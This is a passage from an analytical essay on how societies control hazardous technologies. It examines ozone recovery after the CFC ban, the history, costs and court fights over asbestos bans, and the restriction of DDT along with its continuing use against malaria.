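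The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed stocks and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, which more than reversed the increase. The episode fits the idea that control is easier when there are few producers. Governments had closed the large plants with little trouble, and the violations came from a trade with many small workshops, supplied by hidden producers.

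Enforcement succeeded because scientists happened to have instruments downwind of the emissions. Many regions have no such instruments. At their November 2026 meeting, members failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on further measures against illegal trade.

### Recovery and the damage avoided

The ozone layer recovers slowly because CFCs last so long. Even with no new emissions, the atmosphere loses only about 2% of its CFC-11 each year. Chlorine and bromine in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000.

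Weather hides this decline from one year to the next. The 2025 ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air cold over a wider area. NOAA quotes an estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

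The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Cassella (2026), in *NASA Confirms*, puts the recovery of the Antarctic hole in the 2070s. Outside the polar regions, ozone should recover well before chlorine returns to its 1980 level, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

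Industrial countries took about nine years from the 1987 Montreal Protocol to end CFC production for most uses, and developing countries took about 23. That was fairly quick for such widely used chemicals, but the harm will continue for more than half a century after the phase-out.

Without controls, the harm would have been far greater. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, modelled a world in which production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in summer at middle latitudes. In 2020 the EPA estimated that the treaty would prevent 443 million skin cancer cases and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases,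 and IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations, cites an estimate that the original controls will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

These figures compare the treaty with a world in which nobody ever acted. That world is unlikely, because people would have noticed the sunburn long before 2065, and governments would then probably have banned CFCs. A ban in 2010, for example, would have prevented much of the modelled damage. But the stock of equipment that needed CFCs would have grown for another two decades, and the extra chlorine would have stayed in the air for most of the century.

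## Asbestos and the cost of what is already installed

Britain banned the last ordinary uses of asbestos in 1999, but about 2,200 people a year there still die of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Most of them breathed the fibres decades before the ban. Much of the material is still in schools, hospitals and houses. CFCs also outlasted their ban inside old equipment, but a refrigerator wears out in a couple of decades, while asbestos board can last as long as the building. Asbestos is the best case for the pessimistic reading because a government can end new use completely and still leave most of the danger in place.

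### Why builders and carmakers used it

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, strong fibres. The fibres do not burn, they resist most chemicals, and some are soft enough to spin and weave. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from asbestos.

A brake turns a car's motion into heat, so its lining has to grip without melting or cracking. Asbestos did this cheaply and kept the heat away from other parts. Workers could also insulate boilers and steel beams by wrapping them in asbestos or spraying it on. Plain cement cracks easily when it bends, but adding about one part asbestos fibre in ten makes it strong enough for thin roofing sheets and for water pipes, which do not rust.

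No single material could replace asbestos in all these uses. Flanagan's US Geological Survey summary, *Asbestos* (2026), lists fifteen substitutes, from glass fibre to talc, each suited to some products. Most were available by the 1970s and a few much earlier. Gee and Greenberg, in their *Asbestos* chapter of the European Environment Agency's case studies, note that many American oil refineries used mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s and 1950s. They blame the slow spread of substitutes, a form of chemical lock-in, on cartels in the asbestos industry and the artificially low price of asbestos.

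Asbestos also saved lives. According to a 1919 estimate, theatre fires killed 2,216 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and asbestos could have prevented 95% of those deaths. As late as 1967, the British medical journal *The Lancet* called it "ludicrous" to outlaw asbestos in all circumstances. The journal greatly underestimated the deaths from asbestos and offered little evidence that the material was irreplaceable.

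### How the fibres cause disease

Cells in the lungs engulf most of the dust that people inhale, but many asbestos fibres are too long to engulf and too durable to dissolve. The cells around these fibres keep releasing substances that inflame and scar the lung. In people exposed to heavy asbestos dust for ten years or more, the scarring can become asbestosis, which makes breathing steadily harder.

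Some fibres reach the lining of the chest, where decades of inflammation can damage the cells' DNA until one turns cancerous. This cancer, mesothelioma, usually kills within a year of diagnosis. It appears on average about 40 years after a person first breathes asbestos, and a few months of exposure can be enough to cause it. Lung cancer takes 20 to 25 years to appear. In one study, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5 and smoking alone by 10, while the two together multiplied it by more than 50. As smoking spread, it became harder to prove that asbestos had caused a particular worker's lung cancer.

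The long delay also made it hard to tell whether a control had worked. Suppose a factory halves its dust in 1950. Doctors cannot know whether that was enough until the 1970s at the earliest. By then the factory may have cut its dust again, so its managers can say that the bad results come from conditions that no longer exist. In 1964 researchers studying workers at a factory in Rochdale, in northern England, suggested that better dust control might have completely eliminated the danger, but few of the workers had spent long enough in the cleaner conditions for a cancer to appear.

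### A century of warnings

Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said ten people had worked in his room when he started, and he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that he had heard factories now took more care over dust. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

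Also in 1906 a French factory inspector, Denis Auribault, reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles. According to Greenberg (2008), their factory had switched from cotton to asbestos only five years earlier. Auribault recommended enclosing the dust and extracting it at the source, but the French government did little. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

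A British government study of 363 asbestos workers, published in 1930, found that a quarter had asbestosis, including two-thirds of those who had done the work for at least twenty years. The true share was probably higher, because the study left out people who had already quit through illness. In response, Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, with medical checks and compensation. Inspectors brought two prosecutions in 37 years under the rules, which covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did not cover the people who cut and fitted the products, even though they often breathed more dust.

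In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that men who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. Company directors tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma and traced all but two to asbestos. Some of the victims had been exposed only by playing on mine waste as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, yet European asbestos imports did not peak until the mid-1970s.

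Ignorance explains some of this delay. Before 1960 nobody had good evidence that a few months' exposure could kill, so Deane's warning justified dust control and medical surveys rather than a ban. But regulators did not enforce even dust control, and Britain took another 35 years after 1964 to ban asbestos. The pessimistic reading fits those years well, because the profits, jobs and habits built around asbestos gave many people a reason to accept weak rules.

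### How Europe reached a ban

British controls tended to follow changes the industry had already made. In 1979 an official inquiry recommended banning sprayed insulation and blue asbestos, one of the more dangerous types. Manufacturers had already withdrawn blue asbestos and largely given up sprayed insulation. The government did not carry out the recommendations until 1982, after a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had developed mesothelioma after working for a few months at an asbestos plant.

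Other European countries acted somewhat sooner. Italy banned asbestos in 1992, Germany and the Netherlands in 1993, and France in 1997. In 1999 the European Union required all its members to ban it by 2005. EU imports, which were above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980, had already fallen to 100,000 tonnes by 1993.

Canada, a large asbestos exporter, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2000 and again on appeal in 2001. The appeal judges accepted that asbestos has no known safe level. They also found that Canada's alternative, the "controlled use" of asbestos products, had not been shown to protect people such as builders and brake fitters. They held that a government may rely on the opinion of a respected minority of scientists and need not quantify the risk.

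### How the American ban failed in court

The United States required much more of its regulator. The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering action on asbestos, and in 1989 it issued a rule banning nearly all asbestos products in three stages ending in 1996. It expected the rule to prevent 202 deaths at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals struck down most of the ban in October 1991.

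The EPA issued the rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which told it to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would reduce a risk to a reasonable level. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) wrote that the agency had compared only a total ban with no further action. He said it should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and weighed the costs and benefits of each option before considering a ban. The EPA had argued that no level of exposure was free of risk, but Smith answered that Congress had not asked it to reduce risk to zero.

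The court also looked at each product separately.

| Product banned | Cost ($ million) | Deaths avoided | Cost per death avoided ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof shingles | 23–34 | 0.32 | 72–106 |
| Cement pipe | 128–227 | 3 | 43–76 |
| Coatings | 46–181 | 3.33 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 4–5 | 0.60 | 7–8 |
| Gaskets | 207–263 | 32 | 6–8 |
| **Whole rule** | **450–800** | **202** | **2–4** |

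The whole rule looks much cheaper per life saved than the bans on any of these products because brakes and similar parts provided nearly three-quarters of the benefit at a fairly low cost. A ban on asbestos brakes alone would have had a better chance in court. Smith called the EPA's work on brakes its most impressive and wrote that he would have been tempted to uphold that part of the rule if the dispute had been only about the figures.

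Asbestos was entrenched in brakes because of the cars already on the road. Most new cars had brakes designed to work without asbestos, but a study the EPA had commissioned warned that asbestos-free replacement linings might not be safe in older cars, whose brakes were designed around it. If older cars braked less well, the ban could cause more deaths in crashes than it prevented from cancer.

Smith also objected that the EPA had not compared the dangers of asbestos with those of its substitutes. Plastic pipe would largely replace asbestos-cement pipe, and that plastic is made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. The EPA argued that a ban would prompt companies to invent better substitutes. The court agreed that this can happen, as it did with CFCs, but wanted stronger evidence before the agency banned a product that had no adequate substitute.

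The long delay before cancers appear made the benefits hard to count. The EPA discounted future deaths at 3% a year, so 100 deaths forty years from now would count as 100 ÷ 1.03<sup>40</sup>, or about 31. It discounted from the date when people breathed the fibres, which made the benefits look larger. Smith thought it should use the date when they fell ill.

The agency had also counted the effects of only thirteen years of exposure. The court thought this too short, since a worker who was twenty in 1991 would face the danger for decades after the count ended. But a longer period would have raised both the cost of substitutes and the number of lives saved, so it might not have strengthened the case for the ban on pipe.

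The ruling left in force a ban on new uses and on products that nobody was making or importing by July 1989. Rothschild (2024) records that the EPA then stopped trying to use the law to ban chemicals already on the market. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

According to Flanagan, American use of asbestos fell anyway, from 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to 500 tonnes or less in every year since 2018, as health fears and lawsuits drove manufacturers to other materials. Europe's bans and America's lawsuits therefore had similar effects on new use, and in both places most of the fall came before a general ban.

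### The second American ban

In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in commercial use. The main use was in plants that make chlorine by passing an electric current through salt water. An asbestos sheet called a diaphragm keeps the chlorine apart from the caustic soda that forms at the same time. Replacing the diaphragm can mean rebuilding much of the plant. Most of these plants must stop using asbestos by 2029 and the rest by 2036. Some gaskets used in disposing of nuclear material may contain it until the end of 2037. The EU's ban also exempted existing diaphragm plants until 2025.

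Gelman (2026), a lawyer, reports in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the Trump administration said in 2025 it would reconsider the rule, but dropped the plan that July. The rule then faced a challenge in the court that had rejected the first ban. Chemical industry associations thought it went too far, while a steelworkers' union and several health groups thought it did too little.

On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed all the challenges. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, wrote that none of the groups had properly shown that the rule harmed its members, so the court could not consider whether the rule was lawful. The industry associations, for example, had not established which companies belonged to them.

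The ban stands, but the judges did not endorse it. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down a similar EPA rule on a solvent (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*). The asbestos rule might also have been struck down if one of the industry groups had listed its members in time. If the deadlines hold, the last use will end 48 years after the first ban. Only about 50 tonnes of fibre were still in use in 2025, so the delay reflects American law more than the difficulty of replacing asbestos.

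### The cost of replacing it, removing it and paying its victims

Replacing asbestos in new products was cheap. The EPA's highest estimate for the 1989 rule was $800 million over thirteen years, or about $62 million a year, which is 25 cents per American. By then, American use had fallen more than 90 percent from its peak, so the estimate covered only the use that remained. Replacing all the asbestos Americans used in 1973 might have cost about fifteen times as much, or $7 billion to $12 billion over thirteen years. This figure is very rough because the early substitutes may have been easier or harder to adopt than the later ones.

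Removing asbestos from buildings costs far more than buying new fibre. Crews must seal off the area, wear respirators, keep the material wet and take it to a special landfill. Scientific American's *Asbestos Revisited* (1997) forecast that the United States would spend several billion dollars on removal and similar work that year. Poland is one of the few countries with a deadline for removing all its asbestos, which it has set for 2032. In 2009 its government estimated that the country had 14.5 million tonnes of asbestos products, mostly cement roofing, and that the programme would cost about 40 billion zloty, or roughly €10 billion. That is about €650 per tonne of product, or some €6,500 per tonne of asbestos, since only about a tenth of the roofing is fibre. In recent years Russian exporters have sold new fibre for about $500 a tonne.

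Most governments let owners leave asbestos in place if it is in good condition, as the EPA advised in 1990. Undamaged asbestos cement releases few fibres, and careless removal can put more into the air than leaving it alone. But someone must then survey the building, keep records and warn every electrician who drills into a wall, for as long as the building stands. These precautions can fail. In 2000 the family of a British surgeon who had died at 47 won £1.15 million in compensation. As a student and trainee he had used the tunnels under a London hospital, where the pipe insulation was damaged.

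Compensation has been the largest recorded cost in the United States. In 2005 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that companies and their insurers had spent about $70 billion up to 2002 on asbestos claims from some 730,000 people. Claimants received about 42 cents of each dollar, and the rest went to lawyers and other legal costs. At least 73 companies facing such claims had gone bankrupt by 2004. The best known, Johns Manville, was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it.

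A bankrupt company can protect its reorganised business from further lawsuits by putting money into a trust that pays present and future victims. In 2011 Congress's auditors counted 60 asbestos trusts holding about $37 billion. The trusts had paid $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims, and many people had claimed from several trusts. Some trusts have too little money to cover expected claims. For years, the Manville trust has paid only about 5% of the value it assigns to each claim.

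In Britain, Turner Brothers arranged in 1994 to pay up to £1 billion in asbestos claims. After adjusting for inflation, this was more than eleven times its peak annual profit of almost £9 million, made in 1965. American claims also brought Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, close to collapse in the early 1990s.

Compensation is a poor measure of the harm, and it is not a control cost either. Gee and Greenberg cite estimates of up to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the EU over 35 years. If each life is valued at €1 million, as transport planners often do, the loss is up to €400 billion.

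### What earlier control would have avoided

Under an earlier ban, manufacturers would still have had to pay for substitutes, but sooner and perhaps for worse materials. The ban would have reduced the other two costs, because there would have been less asbestos to manage or remove and workers would have inhaled less of it. Americans used about 31 million tonnes of asbestos in the twentieth century, roughly half of it after 1960. A ban in the mid-1960s, when the evidence on mesothelioma was already strong, would have kept more than a third of that total out of buildings and vehicles.

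A Dutch study gives the best estimate of the savings from an earlier ban. It concluded that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building and compensation costs. That is more than 60% of the 52,600 victims and 67 billion guilders that the Dutch government expected in total between 1969 and 2030.

The study was done for Greenpeace, which campaigned against asbestos, and the saving does not appear to allow for the extra cost of substitutes between 1965 and 1993. A rough estimate of that cost is possible from the American figures. At fifteen times the EPA's highest yearly estimate, replacing asbestos would have cost about $3.70 per person a year. For some 14 million Dutch people over 28 years, that comes to about $1.5 billion, or 3 billion guilders. Even if the true cost was five times as high,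 the early ban would have saved far more than it cost. This supports the weak version of Collingridge's claim much more strongly than leaded petrol or CFCs do.

Measures short of a ban could also have helped. A former Johns Manville manager later argued that medical research, clear warnings and strict dust control would have saved lives and probably the company as well. He was probably right about asbestosis, which usually develops after years of heavy dust exposure. His argument is weaker for mesothelioma, because dust control in a factory does not protect a carpenter who saws asbestos board twenty years later.

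### When a ban takes full effect

Asbestos shows how much response time depends on what the control is meant to achieve. Britain's ban ended the sale of new asbestos within about a year of the decision, but people still breathe fibres from asbestos that was already installed. In 2022 a parliamentary committee proposed removing all asbestos from public and commercial buildings within 40 years, and the government declined to set a deadline. Even if it had agreed, some people would have breathed fibres until 2062. Death from mesothelioma follows exposure by an average of 40 years, so the last of these deaths would come around the end of the century.

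The European Environment Agency describes such delayed harm as a pipeline of unstoppable consequences. No government could have prevented the deaths of people who had already breathed enough asbestos by the time it acted, but it could still prevent later exposure. A ban on new products prevents some of that exposure because it stops builders from adding to the stock of installed asbestos. It therefore makes sense to count the European bans as successful control of new use but very incomplete control of the hazard.

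The strong version of Collingridge's claim therefore fails for new asbestos products, which rich countries gave up at little cost, but it fits installed asbestos better. Few governments have tried to remove all of it, and the expense is an important reason. The EPA found in November 2024 that disturbing asbestos already in buildings can pose an unreasonable risk, but two years later it had not adopted a rule to address that risk under the law it used for the ban. Older American rules on schools, demolition and workplaces apply, but they mostly govern how the material is managed and do not require owners to remove it.

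### The countries that still use asbestos

The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work causes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide. Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil mine nearly all the new fibre. Most of it goes into roofing sheets, pipes and other building materials in Asia.

Flanagan's estimate of 960,000 tonnes for world asbestos production in 2025 is probably too low. It is well below the 1.2 million tonnes that USGS (2025) estimated for 2024, and Kazan-Allen (2026), in *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain*, quotes an unnamed source who said that newer data showed Russia producing at its usual level. Kazan-Allen campaigns for a worldwide ban, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's health. Replacing Flanagan's 310,000 tonnes for Russia with the 600,000 to 715,000 tonnes of earlier years raises the world total to about 1.3 million.

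Brazil's only asbestos mine has stayed open even though the Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld the ruling in 2023. In 2024 the state of Goiás, where the mine operates, passed a law giving it five years to close. The five years begin only when the company and the state agree on a closure plan, and they had not done so by September 2025. Brazil mined about 167,000 tonnes of asbestos in 2024.

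Importing countries have not even secured a right to be warned about chrysotile. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty with 167 members, keeps a list of hazardous chemicals that exporters may still ship, but only in line with the importing country's decision on whether to accept them. The other commercial types of asbestos are already on the list, and according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), the members have agreed that chrysotile meets all the criteria for listing. But every member must consent to a listing, and a few have always refused.

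The objectors have changed over time. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan (Insurance Journal, 2011). Canada later dropped its opposition and banned asbestos in 2018, after its last mines had closed. In 2023 they were Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Pakistan, as Kazan-Allen reports in *UN Convention Defiled*. That year other members proposed a second list that would not need unanimous consent, but the proposal fell just short of the three-quarters majority it needed. Another attempt to list chrysotile failed in 2025.

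The Montreal Protocol avoided this kind of deadlock partly because its members could tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote. The producers' interests also differed. DuPont could hope to sell replacements for CFCs, but a company that owns an asbestos mine cannot use the mine to make glass fibre, and a town that depends on it has even fewer alternatives.

Meanwhile, the amount of installed asbestos keeps growing. If most of the world's 1.3 million tonnes of asbestos a year goes into cement, and makes up a tenth of that cement, manufacturers are producing perhaps 10 million tonnes of asbestos cement annually. At that rate, the world's buildings gain as much asbestos material in less than two years as Poland is trying to remove over more than two decades.

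## DDT and control that leaves some uses in place

The United States banned nearly all farm use of DDT in 1972, and a treaty has restricted the insecticide worldwide since 2004. Yet India still had a DDT factory in 2025, and South Africa and Zimbabwe still relied on spraying DDT inside houses to kill the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Governments left this use legal on purpose, so its survival is a failure of control only if control means complete removal. Some critics say governments restricted DDT too much and that millions of people died of malaria as a result.

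### How DDT kills insects and why it lasts

A nerve cell sends a signal by letting sodium in through channels, which then close. DDT holds the channels open, so the nerve keeps firing until the insect goes into spasms and dies. An insect can absorb a fatal dose through its feet by standing on a sprayed surface. Dry DDT powder passes through human skin much less easily, and in the 1940s armies dusted soldiers and refugees with it to kill the lice that spread typhus.

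DDT was cheap and killed many kinds of insect. It worked for months after spraying because sunlight, water and microbes break it down slowly. Half the DDT in a field can take two to fifteen years to disappear, and much of it turns into DDE, a similar chemical that lasts even longer.

Both chemicals dissolve in fat, so animals store them instead of excreting them. A fish keeps most of the DDT from all the plankton it eats, and a bird most of the DDT from all the fish it eats. In a Long Island salt marsh in the 1960s, biologists found 0.04 parts per million in plankton and 75 in a gull, almost 1,900 times as much. In birds of prey, DDE reduces the calcium that reaches the eggshell, and the thin shells break in the nest. Fewer than 500 pairs of bald eagles remained in the mainland United States in 1963, according to *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar*, from the Environmental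 Defense Fund, the campaign group whose lawsuits led to the American ban. Biologists did not discover the thinning until the late 1960s, so it was the kind of newly discovered harm that Parson expects governments to control slowly.

### How resistance spreads

Insects become resistant in two main ways, according to *Mapping a Quantitative Trait Locus (QTL) conferring pyrethroid resistance*. A mutation can change the part of the nerve that the insecticide targets, or the insect can produce more of the enzymes that break down the insecticide. Spraying then helps the few resistant insects by killing their competitors.

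Suppose one mosquito in 10,000 is resistant, and the spray kills 90% of the ordinary mosquitoes it reaches. If it reaches all of them, the ratio of resistant to ordinary mosquitoes rises tenfold in each generation, and after four generations the two are equally common. If it reaches only one in ten, 91% of the ordinary mosquitoes survive each generation, and the same change takes about 98 generations. A generation lasts a few weeks in the tropics, so this takes months in the first case and several years in the second. Real populations usually change more slowly, because many resistance genes give full protection only to insects that inherit two copies.

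Farm spraying can ruin an insecticide for malaria control because it reaches mosquito larvae in ditches and flooded fields, while indoor spraying reaches only the adults that enter houses. In 1981 Chapin and Wasserstrom argued in *Nature* that heavy spraying of crops had helped malaria return in Central America and India.

### American use before the ban

Americans used nearly 80 million pounds of DDT in 1959, the peak year, but only about 13 million in 1971, according to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). Use had therefore fallen by more than four-fifths before the ban. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) attributes the decline to resistant insects, better insecticides, public concern and earlier restrictions.

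The US Department of Agriculture began to phase out DDT in its own programmes in 1958. It sprayed 4.9 million acres with DDT in 1957 and just over 100,000 in 1967. It then cancelled the registrations that made particular uses legal, first for houseflies, dairies and some crops, then for gardens, tobacco and 50 food crops. By 1971 the main crops still treated with DDT were cotton, citrus and some vegetables, and more than 80% of the DDT was used on cotton.

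Only one American company, Montrose Chemical, still made DDT. Exports rose from 12% of American production in 1950 to 67% in 1969, and American and UN aid agencies bought large quantities for malaria control. The 1972 ban, like the last American limits on lead in petrol, came after users had made the easiest changes, so its cost is weak evidence of what a ban in 1959 would have cost.

### The examiner's finding and the reversal

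In January 1971, after the Environmental Defense Fund won a court order, the EPA announced that it intended to cancel the remaining registrations. Thirty-one companies that made DDT products asked for a hearing. The hearing lasted seven months, and 125 expert witnesses testified.

The hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended in April 1972 that the essential uses continue. He found that DDT was not a cancer hazard to people and that the uses under review did not harm fish or birds. In June the EPA's Administrator, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him. Ruckelshaus gave more weight to the evidence that DDT persists, travels far from where farmers spray it and builds up in animals. He also thought its benefits were small because farmers had effective and less harmful substitutes.

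Ruckelshaus had a stronger case on wildlife, because of the evidence on eggshells, than on cancer, though in 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans. An appeals court upheld the ban in December 1973 because it found "substantial evidence" for it, a lower standard than proof. The EPA was also in a better position than it would be over asbestos, because pesticide law made manufacturers show that their products were safe.

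The ban took effect at the end of 1972. Farmers had six months to prepare, partly because many would switch to organophosphates, which break down faster than DDT but can quickly poison the people who handle them. The ban did not cover public health, quarantine, exports or a few minor crops. ELR's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973) records that the EPA ended the last farm registrations in April 1973.

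The agency could still allow DDT in an emergency. In 1974 it let the Forest Service spray against an outbreak of tussock moths in the Northwest, because no other insecticide was effective. In 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds on 450,000 acres of cotton.

DDT in the American diet fell by 86% between 1970 and 1973, according to figures in EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975). Some of that decline came before the ban. The amount in people's body fat fell by only about a quarter between 1971 and 1973, because the body gets rid of DDT slowly.

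### Farm fields and bedroom walls

Many malaria mosquitoes rest on walls after biting someone. Indoor spraying coats the walls with insecticide that kills them, usually before they can infect anyone else. DDT's persistence, a drawback in a field, is useful on a wall because spray teams need to return only once or twice a year.

Indoor spraying also uses far less DDT than farming did.

| Use of DDT | Tonnes |
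|---|---|
| All uses in the United States, 1959 | 36,000 |
| All uses in the United States, 1971 | 5,900 |
| Louisiana's request for cotton, 1975 | 1,000 |
| Disease control worldwide, 2014 | 3,772 |
| Disease control worldwide, 2023 | 369 |

In 2023, the whole world used just over a third as much DDT against disease as Louisiana had once wanted for a single season's cotton. But indoor spraying puts the chemical where people sleep. In *DDT*, van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues (2025) cite a World Health Organization assessment that found worrying levels of exposure in some areas, particularly for unborn children, breastfed babies and spray workers.

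### The treaty exemption

The Stockholm Convention, which covers long-lasting chemicals that build up in living things, came into force in 2004 and now has 186 members. It aims to eliminate most of the chemicals it covers but only restricts DDT. Countries may make or use DDT only for public health, and only when they have no safer, effective and affordable alternative, according to *Collective Action against DDT*, a summary by the treaty's own staff at the BRS Secretariat.

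A country that intends to make or use DDT must join a public register and report every three years. A group of experts reviews the evidence every two years, and the treaty's members then decide whether anyone still needs DDT. The treaty sets no end date for the exemption. The exemption resembles the one for CFCs in asthma inhalers, except that mosquitoes can become resistant to a substitute that worked well at first.

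Eight of the 21 countries that have joined the register have left. Several others have stopped using DDT but have not withdrawn, and Eswatini, Mauritius and Uganda want to keep it for emergencies. The system depends on honest reporting. The Gambia reported using DDT from 2009 to 2011 without ever joining the register. *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* lists more than 155 tonnes for North Korean farms, a use the treaty does not allow.

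The members have gradually narrowed the exemption. In 2011 the European Union wanted a timetable for ending DDT use, but African countries and India refused, according to Africa Fighting Malaria, a group that campaigned for DDT. The members agreed that countries relying on DDT might need to keep using it until they had suitable alternatives. In April 2025 they found a continuing need "only in a few specific settings", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, although many African countries said they could not stop that year. The members will review the question again in 2027.

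### Who still makes and uses it

A company owned by the Indian government is the only remaining producer of DDT. Van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues put its 2023 output at 309 tonnes, compared with world production of 6,269 tonnes in 2005. India stopped making DDT for its own use in mid-2024 and planned to stop spraying it in April 2025, but continued to make it for export. The company has largely shifted to bed nets and a bacterium that kills mosquito larvae, with help from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund.

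Only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe used DDT in 2023. Most of the recent fall in world use came from India, and use elsewhere has been low but steady. Zimbabwe, the largest African user, averaged 158 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2023.

South Africa sprays DDT on mud and unplastered walls and uses other insecticides elsewhere, partly to slow resistance. According to People's Assembly, a site that tracks parliament, the government told parliament that one of the main malaria mosquitoes is highly resistant to pyrethroids, the most common alternative.

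Malaria is now rising in both countries. South Africa's Mpumalanga province had four times as many cases in January 2026 as a year earlier, according to *As climate shifts, malaria gains ground in southern Africa* (Terra Daily). *Zimbabwe's Gold Rush Adds Fuel to a Deadly Surge in Malaria* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that health experts blame the increase there on funding cuts, climate change and the flooded pits that gold miners leave behind. DDT has not prevented the rise in either country, but the rise gives both governments a reason to be cautious about giving DDT up.

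### The claim that the ban killed millions

A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says that the ban on DDT caused more than fifty million needless deaths. That averages about 1.6 million a year between 1972 and the novel's publication, which could be right only if DDT would have prevented nearly every malaria death.

Supporters of a stronger version of the argument, which does not depend on that number, accept that DDT stayed legal for malaria control. They argue that campaigners and aid donors in rich countries made it unacceptable, and that malaria returned when poorer countries stopped spraying. They usually cite Sri Lanka and South Africa.

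A malaria epidemic in Sri Lanka in the mid-1930s caused about 1.5 million cases and 80,000 deaths. After nearly two decades of DDT spraying, the country recorded 17 cases in 1963, only six of them contracted on the island. The government stopped most spraying that April. By the end of the decade, there had been more than half a million cases.

This is good evidence that DDT worked, but Sri Lanka's government stopped spraying nine years before the American ban and for a different reason. Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth explain in *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (2014) that the World Health Organization's eradication plan called for countries to spray intensively for a few years and stop once transmission ended. Mosquitoes in Greece had already become resistant, so the planners wanted to finish before DDT stopped working. Sri Lanka followed the plan, but then cut its spray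 teams and its checks for new cases too far.

Researchers disagree about whether DDT resistance also contributed to the epidemic of 1967–68. *Taxonomy, Bio-Ecology and Insecticide Resistance of Anopheline Vectors of Malaria* reports that resistance was believed to have played a large part. But *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* cites tests from 1967 and 1968 that found DDT still effective, which makes the cuts in spraying a better explanation. Resistance appeared in 1969 and then spread, and Sri Lanka replaced DDT with the insecticide malathion in 1977. Malaria remained a serious problem in the 1980s, but by 2013, after more than three decades without DDT, the country had no locally caught cases that year.

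South Africa gives the argument more support. In 1996 two provinces replaced DDT with pyrethroids because residents disliked DDT. *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that DDT had eliminated from the country, then returned, probably from Mozambique, and was resistant to pyrethroids. In 2000 the country had 63,663 malaria cases and 453 deaths.

DDT still killed all the mosquitoes in tests, and KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-affected province, brought it back in March 2000. Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010*, report that the province's cases fell from 41,786 in 2000 to 9,473 in 2001. But the province also introduced a better malaria drug in 2001, after the parasite had become resistant to the standard one. *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* adds that spraying began in southern Mozambique in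 October 2000. All three measures probably helped, but they began so close together that it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to DDT.

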